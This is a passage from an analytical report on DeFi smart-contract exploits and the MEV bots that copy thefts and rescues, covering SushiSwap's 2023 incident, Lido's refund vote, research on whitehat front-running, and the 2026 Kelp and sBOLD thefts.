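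GenDetect is designed to start from a confirmed attack, so it can't protect the first victim of a new method. It is fast enough to help the next victim, since matching takes about 0.1 seconds on average and 0.7 seconds at worst, while Ethereum blocks are 12 seconds apart. A detector of this kind might have flagged the copiers at Nomad long before a social media user did, but Nomad would still have had no quick way to stop the bridge. The detector also couldn't have caught a copycat theft in advance if the thief had used a fully closed private channel, as the Lien rescuers did.

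## SushiSwap, 2023: a rescue that bots copied

Eight months after people copied a thief at Nomad, bots copied a rescuer at the exchange SushiSwap. On April 9, 2023, a security researcher known as Trust moved 100 ether out of a user's wallet because a flaw had left it open to theft. Bots copied his method within seconds and took most of the rest. In total, about 1,800 ether, then worth $3.3 million, left the wallet.

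### The night of April 8

SushiSwap users have to give a smart contract permission, called an approval, to move tokens out of their wallets before it can trade for them. Many contracts ask for unlimited approval by default so that users don't have to approve every trade. On Saturday, April 8, SushiSwap's developers launched a new contract for routing trades on 14 networks. A flaw in it let anyone take the tokens that users had approved it to move. The money at risk was in the users' own wallets, as it was at Bancor in 2020.

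Sushi's *RouteProcessor2 Post Mortem* (2023) gives the fullest account of what came next. HYDN, a security firm, found the flaw that night and told the developers, who could not change the contract, pause it or cancel users' approvals. The developers took the contract off the website so that nobody else would approve it, and began listing the exposed wallets while HYDN prepared to empty them all. Most of the money was in one wallet, belonging to an investor known as 0xSifu. The developers recognized the address and contacted him, and he replied that he would cancel his approval.

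Meanwhile, Trust had reported the same flaw through Immunefi, a platform that handles bug reports and rewards. His report was closed automatically because Sushi hadn't yet added the new contract to its reward program. The developers reopened it 20 minutes later and told him they were already looking into the problem. By Sushi's account, he tried to rescue the money within minutes, before 0xSifu had cancelled the approval, and sent his transactions through the mempool.

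Trust got his 100 ether, but bots copied his withdrawal to take what was left in the wallet. Sushi counted 18 copies. *Sushi RouteProcessor2 Post-Exploit Request For Comment*, a request for help that Sushi later posted on another project's forum, lists five payments that came from the copied withdrawals. All five were in blocks no more than three apart, or about 36 seconds, which gives some idea of the bots' speed.

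When someone asked Trust why he hadn't just warned 0xSifu, he said he had thought "every second matters" and had wanted to rescue more wallets. He also hadn't known how "ridiculously advanced" the bots were, according to crypto.news' *Here’s how MEV bots on SushiSwap caused a $3.3m loss*. The bots had rebuilt all three transactions in his rescue. Trust doesn't seem to have been trying to hide anything, but his experience suggests that Robinson's trick of splitting a rescue in two would have been unlikely to work by 2023.

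The accounts disagree about how long Trust waited. Haig writes in *Sushi Plans To Reimburse Victims Of $3.4M Exploit* that Trust acted after hearing nothing from Sushi for several hours. Both versions could be true if Trust had tried other channels before Immunefi. Whether he had received an answer before he acted matters more, and Sushi says he had. Sushi had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but in the replies that the press quoted, Trust doesn't complain of being ignored.

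### Would a thief have got there anyway?

Blockworks' *SushiSwap Smart Contract Bug Leads to $3.3M Hack* reported that Matthew Lilley, Sushi's chief technology officer, blamed Trust for "causing absolute havoc" by using the public mempool while the team was still working on the problem. The security firm BlockSec also called the rescue clumsy in *#8* (2024), an article in its series on the worst incidents of 2023, and criticized Trust for broadcasting it publicly and for taking only 100 ether. BlockSec isn't a neutral judge, since it sells a system for blocking attacks and took some of the money itself that night, though it returned what it took.

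The argument for Trust is that the money was in danger whatever he did. According to Sushi's request, the contract was live for about 12 hours, and HYDN and Trust each found the flaw in that time, so a thief could have found it next. The code had already been on public networks for at least a week, according to Lilley, and nobody had used the flaw, but there was little to steal until the website began sending users to the contract.

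The rescue almost certainly set off the theft. Nobody had touched 0xSifu's wallet in the hours before the rescue, and the copies followed almost at once. Whether the ether would have been lost anyway depends on how much longer 0xSifu needed to cancel the approval.

As a rough calculation, let p be the chance that a thief strikes before the owner cancels, and q the chance that bots copy a public rescue of 100 ether. On average, waiting loses 1,800p ether and acting loses 1,700q, assuming that Trust keeps the 100 ether he rescues either way and saves the rest if nobody copies him. So acting is better only when p is more than about 0.94q.

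Two finders in 12 hours is one every six hours. If thieves arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one arriving would be about 3% in the next ten minutes, 15% in the next hour and 86% in the next 12 hours. This estimate is crude because it rests on only two people, both of whom turned out to be honest. But if bots are certain to copy the rescue, acting is worse than waiting even 12 hours. If Trust had put the chance of copying at only 10%, acting would have seemed better than waiting more than about 36 minutes.

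So Trust could have been right that a thief would find the flaw within hours and still have made the wrong choice. He misjudged the bots, as he said himself. If Sushi's account is right, the wait would probably have been short, because the owner had already promised to cancel.

Trust seems to have come to accept much of this. He told his critics that the community needed clear policies on when such a rescue is right, adding that "it's usually not". He also pointed out that if he had wanted to profit from the flaw, there were far better ways to do it.

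### Private, complete or not at all

A private transaction would have delayed the bots by a few seconds at most. Trust's withdrawal of 100 ether would still have appeared in a public block within seconds, with some 1,700 ether left in the wallet and the method visible for anyone to copy. The usual criticism of Trust is that he should have used a private transaction, and Warren Mercer, HYDN's chief executive, makes it in Blockworks' *SushiSwap Pays $200K Bounty to Recover $600K Stolen by Hackers*.

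BlockSec's other criticism matters as much as the first. Taking all 1,800 ether in a public transaction would have left nothing for later copies, but it would also have risked a bot jumping ahead and taking the whole sum, as one apparently did with the Uniswap tokens in 2020. A rescuer needed to take everything in a private transaction. Even that would have protected only 0xSifu. Other users had approved the contract on other networks, and the first rescue on any of them would have revealed the method. HYDN had been preparing for this by identifying all the exposed wallets before moving funds from any of them.

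Trust was working alone and may not have known about HYDN's preparations. He could still have offered Sushi his help, or contacted 0xSifu directly. Either would have taken him minutes.

Mercer says that he and Sushi considered issuing a general warning to users instead. They feared a repeat of the Multichain theft of 2022, when more thieves joined in after users were told of the danger. Unlike Lien's depositors, 0xSifu could be warned privately, and since most of the money was his, one message could have removed most of the risk.

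An earlier rescue at SushiSwap, in 2021, was more careful. *Two Rights Might Make A Wrong*, by samczsun, describes how a group planned to protect a vulnerable token auction by buying everything left in it and closing it early. They then discovered a second auction, with $8 million committed, that they couldn't close the same way, so they stopped to discuss whether rescuing the first would endanger the second. Trust faced a similar question alone and on a larger scale, with wallets instead of auctions.

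Composable Security, a Polish auditing firm, argues that a lone researcher shouldn't make this decision. It has published a model policy for projects to adopt in advance, under which a researcher first reports the flaw through the project's bounty platform, then through a second channel, then to named partners, waiting a set time at each step. The researcher may go ahead with a rescue only if nobody answers, and only after taking part in at least one successful rescue, testing this one on a private copy of the chain, and having two outsiders confirm the flaw. The researcher must also be "fully aware of the threats associated with MEV bots". Trust would have failed that condition by his own admission, and by Sushi's account he would also have failed the requirement that nobody answer.

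The policy depends on a report reaching someone. Sushi's reward program had automatically closed Trust's report, which can't have reassured Trust, who thought every second mattered. Sushi later promised to add new contracts to the program before putting them on its website. It also concluded that busy contracts should have a pause function, that users should approve one trade at a time, and that auditors shouldn't be rushed.

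Once the theft was public, HYDN had to start its rescue early. It emptied the remaining wallets it could reach and set up a program to get ahead of later attackers. By the time of the post-mortem, it had saved over $750,000 and was still catching tokens that unsuspecting users sent to exposed wallets. Sushi paid HYDN $200,000 for finding the flaw and carrying out the rescue.

### Where 1,800 ether went

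Sushi's figures account for nearly all of the ether. The table combines them with press reports of who returned what.

| Where it ended up | Ether | How it got there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi's operations wallet | About 685 | Returned, over 300 of it by c0ffeebabe |
| 0xSifu | 190 | Returned, probably 100 by BlockSec and 90 by Trust |
| Sushi's rescue contract | 10 | Probably a reward that Trust gave up |
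| Lido, a staking service | About 796 | Paid for a place in a block |
| An unidentified wallet | 94.9 | Kept, at least at first |
| Unexplained | About 24 | May be rounding, since 1,800 is approximate |

The entries for Trust are partly inference. Blockworks reported that 90 of the first 100 ether had been returned and that Trust was donating his 10 ether reward to a recovery fund. Adding BlockSec's 100 ether to the 90 gives the 190 in Sushi's list, and the reward matches the list's 10. This suggests that Sushi's total of 1,800 ether includes the 100 Trust took.

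BlockSec's part shows how hard it was to tell rescuers from attackers. In a post quoted in ForkLog's *BlockSec recovers 100 ETH stolen from SushiSwap hacker* (2023), the firm said its system "immediately detected the attack attempt" and saved some of the money. BlockSec took 100 ether, the same amount Trust had taken, so the "attack" it detected and copied may well have been his rescue.

c0ffeebabe, the pseudonymous operator of an MEV bot, accounts for the largest known sums. SEAL credits c0ffeebabe with saving $582,100 and BlockSec with $187,100. BlockSec's 100 ether implies a price of $1,871 each, which makes c0ffeebabe's share about 311 ether and fits the reports of "over 300". But BlockSec also found that c0ffeebabe's bot had paid 678 ether to a block builder, Beaverbuild, in a single transaction. At the same price, that is about $1.27 million, more than twice the amount SEAL lists as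 saved.

If those 311 ether were all that the bot had left, it took about 990 and spent 69% of them on winning the race. In that case, 0xSifu would have lost 679 ether on that withdrawal even though c0ffeebabe returned everything the bot still held. A lower bid might have lost to a bot whose owner kept the money, though most of the other takers seem to have returned what they had left. More ether was lost to the bidding than to the one wallet that kept its 94.9 ether. Sushi asked that wallet's owner to return the money and warned that it might otherwise report the matter to the authorities. It also promised to cover whatever users didn't get back.

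### Asking Lido for the bribe back

BlockSec estimated that 44.5% of the lost funds went to block builders, who seem to have passed on nearly all of that share in their bids to validators. These validators belonged to Lido, which pools people's ether, has professional operators use it to run validators, and shares out the rewards. Since validators sign blocks without seeing their contents, the operators couldn't have known where the money came from.

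Lido's software then automatically divided the 796 ether, which made up about half of Lido's rewards for the day. Under Lido's rules, 5% of the 796 ether, or 39.8 ether, went to its treasury and another 5% to the operators. The remaining 716 ether went to the stakers and was mixed with other money and locked into 33 new validators. Sushi first thought the treasury held 78 ether from the theft, but that was the treasury's share of the whole day's rewards.

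CoinDesk (2023) reported that nobody was trying to recover the part that had gone to stakers and operators. Lido would have had to take money from thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The other 39.8 ether, about $72,000, was in the treasury, and holders of Lido's LDO token could vote to return it.

The debate was about both whether to give back this money and whether Lido should ever judge where its rewards came from. Hasu, a prominent voice in Lido's governance, argued that the two questions couldn't be separated, because if Lido compensated 0xSifu, every trader who lost money to a sandwich attack could ask for the same, and Lido would end up judging which Ethereum transactions were legitimate. Misha Putiatin, who runs the security firm Statemind, also expected many claims, according to Blockworks' *Lido DAO Governance Unlikely to Return 39 ETH in Sushi Recovery* (2023). Others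 in the *Request For Comment* thread replied that the ether was still stolen property. One of them, Will Harborne, suggested that Lido keep out small claims by helping only with known exploits that had brought it more than 50 ether.

Lido's vote covered only the treasury's share. In the first round, from May 4 to 11, "no action" had 99.92% at one point, but the result flipped overnight, presumably because a few large holders voted. The round ended with 67% in favor of returning the money, but it failed because holders had cast only about 34.5 million of the 50 million votes needed. Lido (2023) recorded this shortfall of nearly a third as 1.55%, apparently a percentage of all one billion LDO in existence. In a second round later that month, only about 13 million LDO voted, 99% of them for no action. The large holders who had wanted to return the money evidently didn't vote again.

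The argument continued after the votes in the thread *A decision on an outflow of ≈40 ETH from the Lido DAO* (2023), where Hasu compared Lido to a subway that a bank robber uses to get away. The robber pays the fare, and nobody thinks the subway has to give it back. The comparison is fair to the operators, who provided an ordinary service and knew nothing about the theft. It works less well for the price, because a subway charges a robber the same fare as anyone else. c0ffeebabe's bot paid 679 ether, most of the loot, because it was bidding against other bots for a wallet full of money.

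A Sushi supporter in the same thread accused Hasu of causing the first vote to fail by not taking part, since even a "no" from him would have counted towards the required turnout. The vote counts don't support this, because the first round fell 15.5 million votes short and all the "No action" votes in the second round, including Hasu's, came to 12.9 million.

Neither round reached the required turnout, so Lido never made a formal decision. A forum member still treated the second Sushi vote as a precedent when someone later asked Lido, in *Proposal*, for about 82 ether that had been paid to its validators. The member cited the 99% vote for no action and repeated Hasu's warning about endless claims, but did not mention the first vote, in which two thirds had wanted to give the money back.

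## How often a defender can get there first

The bots that copied Trust's rescue at SushiSwap would have copied a theft in the same way. A defender can also run such a bot, take the money before a pending theft goes through, and return it. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) found that this could have stopped dozens of attacks, but *BACKRUNNER* (Shou, Ke and colleagues, 2024) found that it had largely stopped working. The two teams studied different years and made very different assumptions about what a defender can see.

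### A year of transactions, replayed

Qin and colleagues wrote a program that takes a profitable transaction and tries to build a working copy that pays somebody else. They tested it on all of the about 2.8 billion transactions made from August 2021 to July 2022 on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a rival network that runs the same kind of smart contracts. The program could have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain. A simple generalized front-runner would have made less than a tenth of the Ethereum sum.

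The transactions the program could copy included 35 known attacks, 13 on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. The profit from these attacks was $73.74 million on Ethereum and $22.39 million on BNB Smart Chain, together about half of everything the program could have earned. The paper's introduction gives $73.74 million as the total for all 35, but its detailed breakdown shows that this figure covers only Ethereum. Qin and colleagues looked for attacks among the 100 most profitable copies on each network rather than starting from a list of all attacks, so the count of 35 can't be read as a success rate.

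The program took 0.07 seconds on average to build a copy. In a 26-day live test on Ethereum, it finished 99.68% of its copies before the next block arrived. On BNB Smart Chain, where a block came every three seconds, it finished 99.49% in time over 14 days. The researchers never sent the copies, so these tests don't show how often the program would have won the race.

### A copier that always goes first

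Qin and colleagues assumed in their replay that the copier would win. They gave it the powers of a miner, so it could see every pending transaction, including private ones, and put its copy ahead of any of them. They also assumed that it had enough money to start with, that nobody could get ahead of it, and that the people it copied didn't know about it and so took no precautions. This is a sensible way to study a threat because it shows the worst a copier could do, but it means the results are an upper limit on what a defender could achieve.

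A real miner had these powers only in its own blocks. A pool with a quarter of Ethereum's mining power, slightly more than SparkPool had in 2020, would have set the order for about a quarter of the transactions. A quarter of the profits on Ethereum would have been about $37 million, but three transactions made up about 40% of the total, so the pool's actual share would have depended a lot on luck.

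### Seventeen visible transactions out of 158

Shou and colleagues had run their own copying bot for over six months, but its results disappointed them. To find out why, they collected 158 transactions from 54 attacks between January 2023 and May 2024, with losses from $100,000 to $200 million. They then checked records from their own nodes and from the monitoring company Blocknative to see which transactions had been public before they reached a block.

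Only 17 of the attacks were publicly visible in advance. Copying bots intercepted 18 and saved less than $31.5 million, or 8.7% of the losses. A bot can't copy a transaction it can't see, so one of these counts may be wrong, or a bot may have seen a transaction that the researchers couldn't. Shou and colleagues write that malicious bots compete in these races alongside whitehat ones, so some bot owners may have kept the money, and the amount actually saved may be smaller.

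Still, the bots seem to have intercepted nearly every theft that was in public view, which fits what Qin and colleagues found about speed. A rough formula helps to show what held the defenders back. Let v be the share of thefts that a defender can see in advance, c the share of those it can copy, w its chance of winning the race, and f the share of the money that goes on fees. If all thefts are the same size and these numbers don't depend on one another, the defender saves this fraction of the money:

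v × c × w × (1 − f)

In the replay, v and w are both 1 and f is small. In Shou and colleagues' data, v is 17/158, or about 0.11, and they report that more than 30% of the money rescued from the visible attacks went to block builders and fees. So even a defender who could copy every visible attack and win every race would save only about 7.5%. The reported 8.7% is a little higher, perhaps because the visible thefts were larger than average or because fees hadn't been subtracted. Faster copying wouldn't have helped much, because most of the thefts weren't visible.

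### Six bots and $3,000

In September 2023, Shou and colleagues staged a theft in public view to see what would happen. They put $3,000 into a deliberately flawed contract on BNB Smart Chain, attacked it themselves with a public transaction, and watched the mempool. At least six bots tried to get ahead of them. The bots placed 189 bids in under 600 milliseconds and drove the fee from 10 gwei to 60,000 gwei per unit of gas, so that fees took about 80% of the money. They report that less than $500 was left, although fees of 80% would leave $600.

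The six bots bid about 50 times as fast as the two that Daian and colleagues watched in 2018. Nobody can bid that fast by hand, so a defender has to decide beforehand how much of the owner's money their bot may spend.

This was one test with a small sum, and 80% is probably not typical. Fees took a smaller share of the money in the real attacks that Shou and colleagues studied. But bots still paid heavily in November 2026, when the theft from the sBOLD vault brought block builders $1.78 million, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum*.

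### Thieves learn to hide

Two other teams measured how many attacks used private transactions. *Demystifying Private Transactions and Their Impact in PoW and PoS Ethereum* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 15 months before Ethereum replaced its miners in September 2022 with the 15 months after. *LookAhead* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2024) examined 142 attacks on Ethereum and found that 80 (56.3%) had used private channels. The table shows their results alongside those of the two copying studies.

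| Study | Period | What the researchers counted | Share hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | June 2021 to September 2022 | 189 attacks | 10.6% |
| Qin and colleagues | August 2021 to July 2022 | 17 theft transactions on Ethereum | At most 29% |
| Ren and colleagues | First half of 2022 | Attacks on Ethereum | 44.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues | September 2022 to December 2023 | 85 attacks | 41.2% |
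| Ren and colleagues | Second half of 2023 | Attacks on Ethereum | 77.8% |
| Shou and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2024 | 158 attack transactions on several networks | 89% |

The estimates differ widely. Ren and colleagues report 44.4% for the first half of 2022, while Lyu and colleagues report 10.6% for a longer period that includes it. The teams worked from different lists of incidents, which probably explains most of the gap. Shou and colleagues counted transactions instead of attacks, so a thief who sent many private transactions would weigh more heavily in their figure. But both teams that measured two periods found a steep rise.

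The entry for Qin and colleagues comes from their list of the most profitable copies, which shows whether each original had appeared on the public network. At least 12 of the 17 theft transactions had. The list also includes 12 transactions from self-described whitehats, who sent 10 of them privately to miners. So in 2021 and 2022 it was mostly rescuers who hid their transactions, much as the Lien group had done, while many thieves still sent theirs where anyone could copy them. It was therefore more reasonable then than it would be now to assume that a copier could see every transaction.

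The attack counts in the table end in May 2024, and the newer figures mostly concern trades. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, about 48 a day, compared with the average of 28 a day that Heimbach and colleagues found over three years. One bot made nearly 65% of the 2,932 attacks. Leaked private transactions could in principle expose a theft as easily as a trade, but only to the few bots that receive the leaks, and a defender can't count on running one of them.

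On several other networks, defenders have no public mempool to watch. Heimbach and colleagues note that Solana and Monad send transactions straight to whoever will propose the next blocks, and that on Base and Arbitrum only a central operator sees them before they execute. Tron has a public mempool but processes transactions in order of arrival. By Tron's own account, this prevents around 98% of front-running. If so, it also prevents a defender from overtaking a thief.

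### Before the theft or after it

Shou and colleagues proposed two ways around the problem and built both into a system called BACKRUNNER. Most thieves put their own program on the ledger before they run it, and in that interval BACKRUNNER tries to turn the program into a rescue. After a theft, it also looks for other contracts with the same weakness and moves their money to safety before anyone repeats the attack.

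A defender often has time for either. Of the 54 attacks, 50 left at least a second between the thief's preparations and the theft, and in a replay BACKRUNNER produced a working rescue for 38 of the 54. Later thefts can also be much larger than the first. The first attack on a project called INS20 took $2,000, and later ones took more than $692,000. At the exchange Curve, the first theft took $11 million and later ones took over $60 million. GenDetect, from Cai and colleagues, only raises an alert in such cases.

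In live use, BACKRUNNER saved $11.2 million in 28 incidents:

| When it acted | Incidents | Money saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the theft | 8 | $3.4 million |
| After a theft, automatically | 18 | $620,000 |
| After a theft, with manual changes | 2 | $7.2 million |

So nearly two thirds of the money came from two rescues that the software couldn't complete by itself. The 18 automatic rescues protected more than 8,100 people, for an average of about $77 per person. A bug also caused BACKRUNNER to miss one chance to act before a theft, and a lack of computing power caused it to skip 17 chances to act after a theft.

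The paper's summary gives the duration as two months, while its list of contributions gives one. Two months is probably right, because the system ran in December 2023 and again in May 2024. Ten of the 14 authors worked for three blockchain companies, Fuzzland, Ironblocks and Semantic Layer Labs, which had an interest in showing that the older method was obsolete and that their own worked. The first claim has independent support from Lyu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues, all university researchers, who found the same move to private transactions. The rescue figures come from the BACKRUNNER team's own account.

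### Taking money that nobody has stolen yet

When BACKRUNNER acts before a theft, it takes money from people who haven't lost anything and may not know that anything is wrong. If the rescue works, the theft never happens, so it is hard to show afterwards that there would have been one.

The case for acting is stronger for BACKRUNNER than it was for Trust. He had to guess whether a thief would find the flaw in the next few minutes or hours, whereas BACKRUNNER acts when somebody has already built a program that can empty the contract. But the person who built it may be another rescuer. On Qin and colleagues' list, self-described whitehats sent 12 of the 29 transactions that belonged to known attacks on Ethereum. A bot that treated every such program as a threat would have interrupted some of those rescues, and perhaps started a bidding war with the rescuer.

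A transaction that can be copied for profit isn't necessarily an attack. Qin and colleagues' program could have made about $30 million on Ethereum by copying 14 transactions that involved unreported flaws. One flaw exposed $28.58 million in deposits, which apparently reached their intended destination only because no copying bot interfered. A bot that took those deposits to protect them would have caused the loss it was meant to prevent, at least until it returned them. Returning them might have been difficult, because Qin and colleagues later tried to contact the people behind the flawed contracts and couldn't identify any of them.

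A program that looks for the most profitable version of an attack may take more than the thief would have. In the replay, BACKRUNNER's rescues before the theft took $114 million, 15.6% more than the thieves had taken. The owners are better off only if the rescuer returns all of it, so they have to trust a rescuer they didn't choose.

Shou and colleagues made it a rule to try to reach the developers first, and to go ahead with a rescue only with permission or after two hours without an answer. For rescues after a theft, one of them also checked each transaction by hand. The team reports that it returned the money and caused no collateral damage.

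The Lien rescue showed that two hours is a short time to find the right person, but many attacks happen much faster. Ren and colleagues found that over 60% of attackers left at least 100 seconds between putting their program on the ledger and using it, so up to 40% left less. In the eight cases where BACKRUNNER acted first, either the developers must have answered quickly or the attackers must have been slow. Projects could remove the wait by deciding in advance who may rescue their funds and when, in a policy like the one Composable Security has published. A bot could then act within seconds, but the project would have to accept any mistakes it made.

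### Stopping the contract instead

Ren and colleagues suggest using the warning time to pause the contract. Their example is Conic Finance, a DeFi project that lost more than $3 million on July 21, 2023. The thief sent the attack privately, so no bot could have copied it in the mempool. But the thief's program had already been on the ledger for 36 seconds, with its target's address visible, and Conic's contract had an emergency shutdown. An automatic alarm connected to that shutdown might have prevented the theft.

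A pause leaves the money where it is and gives bots no withdrawal to copy. If the alarm was false, the operators can lift the pause, although customers can't use the service in the meantime. Pausing requires a shutdown function, which Nomad lacked. The operators also have to let software trigger it, because 36 seconds is too little time for people to confer.

The detector that Ren and colleagues built wrongly flagged 0.16% of harmless contracts. People put about 796,000 contracts on Ethereum between June 2022 and June 2024. If nearly all were harmless, the detector would have raised about 1,270 false alarms, or almost two a day. A single project could ignore most of these by responding only to contracts that it could tell were targeting it. But it would then miss many attacks, because the victim could be identified beforehand from only 202 of the 375 malicious contracts in the team's collection.

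*On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation* proposes building the detector into the contract, so that it checks each transaction during execution and can block those it flags. The contract then doesn't need a warning or a view of the mempool, and private transactions have to pass the same check as public ones. In tests on attacks outside its training data, the best model caught over 97%, and each check would have cost less than $2 on Ethereum. Its overall accuracy was 90%, and its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, was 82%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 12% of the ordinary transactions in the test, which an exchange using it to block attacks would have refused.

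## Two thefts of 2026 that bots took over

Most thieves now hide their transactions, but bots still find some thefts they can copy. In two cases in late 2026, bots took more of the money than the thief did. A bot called Yoink captured about $7.7 million in September and spent 0.6% of it to get ahead of the thief. In November, bots copied a theft from a vault run by the asset manager K3 Capital and spent about 61% of what they took competing for position.

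### A $7.7 million wallet

Kelp is a DeFi project that issues a token called rsETH to people who stake ether through it. On September 15, 2026, Yoink overtook a thief and captured about $7.7 million of rsETH from a user's wallet. It paid a block builder about 18.93 ether, or $46,000, for its place in the block. Kelp then placed a 24-hour pause on the address that had received the tokens.

The pause kept the tokens in place for a day, which left time to contact the bot's operator. Kelp could impose the pause because it controls rsETH. Ether has no issuer with that power, so once the block had joined the chain, no one could freeze the $46,000 without a chain-wide freeze like those a few networks have carried out.

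Kelp had used a much broader pause that April, after a separate theft of about $292 million in rsETH from its bridge. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that Kelp froze its core contracts about 46 minutes after the theft. The freeze came too late to save the $292 million, but it blocked two further attempts.

### Eight minutes at sBOLD

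K3 Capital's sBOLD vault takes deposits of BOLD, a token designed to be worth one dollar, and invests them in the lending system that issues BOLD. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) takes its timeline of the theft from an investigation by Bitquery, a blockchain analysis firm. The main withdrawals began at 7:25:23 a.m. New York time on November 18 and ended at 7:33:35, about 41 blocks later. The security firm Blockaid published an alert at 7:50, and at 8:08 K3 announced that it had paused the contracts.

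Molly White, who keeps a running record of cryptocurrency failures, puts the pause at 40 minutes after the first transactions, "well after the money was gone". K3 paused slightly faster than Kelp had in April. The vault lost an average of about $83,000 per block. If the money had left at a steady rate, a pause one minute after the start would have saved about $3 million. An automatic alarm of the kind Ren and colleagues suggested might have triggered a pause that quickly, but people reading alerts could not have.

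Bitquery counted 97 transactions and a loss of $3.42 million, while Blockaid reported about 34 transactions and $3.43 million in an early alert. The loss totals are so close that the two firms were probably describing the same losses but counting different transactions. Both loss figures are estimates by outside investigators.

Accounts of the cause also differ. Bitquery says the vault ignored small amounts of collateral when it priced its shares, so people could buy them for less than they were worth. According to Radar Digital, K3 blamed a failure in how the vault managed permissions when it converted tokens. Both could be right if the pricing error made the theft profitable and a missing permission check let outsiders carry out the conversion. Bitquery rejected an early theory that the attackers had liquidated their own loans, because it found no such liquidations.

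ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the sBOLD Smart Contracts* (2025), published 18 months before the theft, had already reported incorrect price conversions in this vault, and K3 corrected them. ChainSecurity wrote that better testing should have caught several of the problems. It judged that the final version had "a good level of security", with the usual warning that an audit can't find every flaw. The earlier findings don't prove that K3 neglected a fix. Bitquery had not checked which version of the code K3 was running, and CoinLab warns against inferring neglect from a resemblance to an old finding.

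### Who ended up with the money

Radar Digital reports that one bot withdrew $1.91 million from sBOLD, 56% of the loss. It also reports that builders received about $1.78 million and the original attacker's wallets about $520,000. These figures add up to more than the vault lost because the bots paid the builders out of what they had taken. The table counts each dollar once, which assumes that the attacker's wallets paid none of the $1.78 million.

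| | rsETH, September | sBOLD, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total taken | About $7.7 million | About $3.42 million |
| Paid for position | $46,000 (0.6%) | $1.78 million (52%) |
| Kept by the original thief | Apparently nothing | $520,000 (15%) |
| Left with the bots | About $7.65 million (99.4%) | About $1.12 million (33%) |

The main bot at sBOLD may not have made the biggest profit. The bots paid $1.78 million in bids in total. The other bots took about $990,000 between them. If they spent all of it on bids, the main bot paid the remaining $790,000 and kept $1.12 million. If they spent nothing, the main bot paid the full $1.78 million and kept only $130,000, a quarter of what the thief kept. If every bot paid the same share of its takings, the main bot kept about $740,000.

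The builders probably kept very little. Titan built most of the blocks that contained the main bot's transactions, but according to K3, builders passed nearly all the payments on to the addresses that collect validators' fees. Radar Digital says there is no evidence that the operators behind these addresses knowingly took part. K3 could ask them for the money, but Sushi tried this with Lido in 2023 without success.

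K3 offered a reward of 15% of whatever people returned. White describes the recovery plan as largely "ask the attackers nicely to return the funds". The thief and the bots had only about $1.64 million left, so even if all of them had accepted, the depositors would have received $1.39 million after the reward, or 41% of their loss. On the same terms, the owner of the rsETH would have recovered about 84%.

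Matos, in *Digital “Robin Hood” bots steal from hackers*, gives a general formula for this. The expected recovery is

P × (1 − b) × (1 − l)

where P is the chance that somebody intervenes, b the share paid as a reward and l the share lost to failures or leaks. With P at 1, b at 0.15 and l at 0.52, it gives the 41% for sBOLD. Matos expects legal protection for rescuers to raise P and agreed rewards to limit b. At sBOLD, neither would have mattered as much as l, which was mostly the cost of bidding. The formula also has no separate term for a bot operator who refuses to return anything, so that has to count as a failure.

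### Why Yoink paid so little

The 52% isn't quite comparable with the 0.6%, because it is a share of the whole loss, including the thief's part. The bots at sBOLD took about $2.9 million and paid about 61% of that, roughly a hundred times Yoink's rate.

The number of rivals could explain a gap this large. A bot with no rival needs to pay only enough to get ahead of the thief's transaction. If the bids are visible, the winning bid can jump from almost none of the money at stake to almost all of it when a second, equally capable bot arrives. A third or fourth bot makes much less difference.

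In a sealed auction, a bot has to estimate the chance q that it has a rival. A tiny bid wins whenever there is no rival, so on average it earns at least 1 − q of the prize. Bidding a share b of the prize leaves at most 1 − b, even if the bid is certain to win, so the bot should never bid a share larger than q. A bot that estimates a 10% chance of a rival should bid at most 10%, and one that bids 61% must have estimated that a rival was more likely than not.

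This assumes that a losing bid costs nothing and that the bot's operator cares only about average profit. A low bid also reveals less than a high one, because a bot that expected a rival might still bid 0.6%, though it would usually lose. Yoink won, which suggests that no other bot made a serious bid.

sBOLD probably attracted more bots. Its money left in many withdrawals over 41 blocks, so a bot that missed the first could copy a later one. The thefts also used flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within one transaction, so the bots needed little money of their own. Payments for position reached 44 ether in a single block, more than twice what Yoink paid for the rsETH, although the entire vault was worth less than half as much as the rsETH.

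A bot can also win cheaply for reasons that have nothing to do with how many capable rivals it has. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on a forum run by Flashbots, examines sandwich attacks in which the bots kept almost all the proceeds. The three most profitable made $4.70 million at a recorded cost of $7.05. Perhaps a private transaction had leaked to only one bot, or had arrived so late that only one had time to respond. The bot and the builder might also have the same owner, who pays for the right to the whole block instead of for a place in it. The post also considers whether the accounting is wrong. Although these were sandwich attacks rather than thefts, any of these explanations could apply to Yoink.

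Bids may also have been lower because the tokens were rsETH. A bot that seizes $7.7 million of rsETH has to sell it, which could push down the token's price, and Kelp can block the sale. A cautious bot would therefore value the tokens at less than $7.7 million. It would also need ether to pay the builder, either from its own funds or from selling some of the tokens immediately.

Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The losing bids would help, since several serious offers below $46,000 would show that Yoink had rivals who valued the tokens at much less than their market price. But private auctions don't record losing bids on the ledger, so probably only the builders and bidders have them.

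### Rescuer or second thief

When a bot takes money from a thief, its operator may not have decided to do so. In August 2024, a bot took nearly 4,000 ether from the Ronin bridge. BitDegree's *Bot Returns $10M in ETH to Ronin Network After Accidental Attack* reports that the bot seems to have beaten an attacker to the money unintentionally. Its operator returned about $10 million, and Ronin's team called the operator a "white hat" and promised a $500,000 reward.

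The bot that c0ffeebabe ran at SushiSwap did something similar in July 2023, during a series of thefts that affected the exchange Curve and several other projects. It got ahead of the attackers and recovered $5.4 million, though Fortune (2023) suggests this may have been luck. c0ffeebabe returned the money after talking to Curve's team.

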